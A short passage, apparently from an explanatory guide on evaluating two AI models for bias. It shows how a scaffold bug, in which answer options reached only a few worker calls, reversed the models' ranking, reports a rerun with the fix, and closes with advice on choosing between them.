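| Scaffold, open-ended | 54 | 50 | +0.5 | −2.0 to +3.0 |

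With answer options, the order of A and B reverses, and the lead is more than three standard errors in both orders. In the logs, the options reached only 5% of the worker calls. On the anchor questions, the gap between A and B is about the same in the scaffold as in direct calls, which also suggests that losing this text caused the reversal.

The company then adds the options to every worker call and runs the 800 questions again. A alone is safe on 64 questions and B alone on 48, so A leads by 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +4.6. Adding the options moved the gap by 6.5 points, more than three standard errors, so their absence explains most of the reversal.

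If the system makes multiple-choice decisions and the company can't repair it, B is the better choice. If the company can repair it, or if the system writes free-text replies, the test shows no clear difference between the models on bias, and the company can choose on price or on another safety property.
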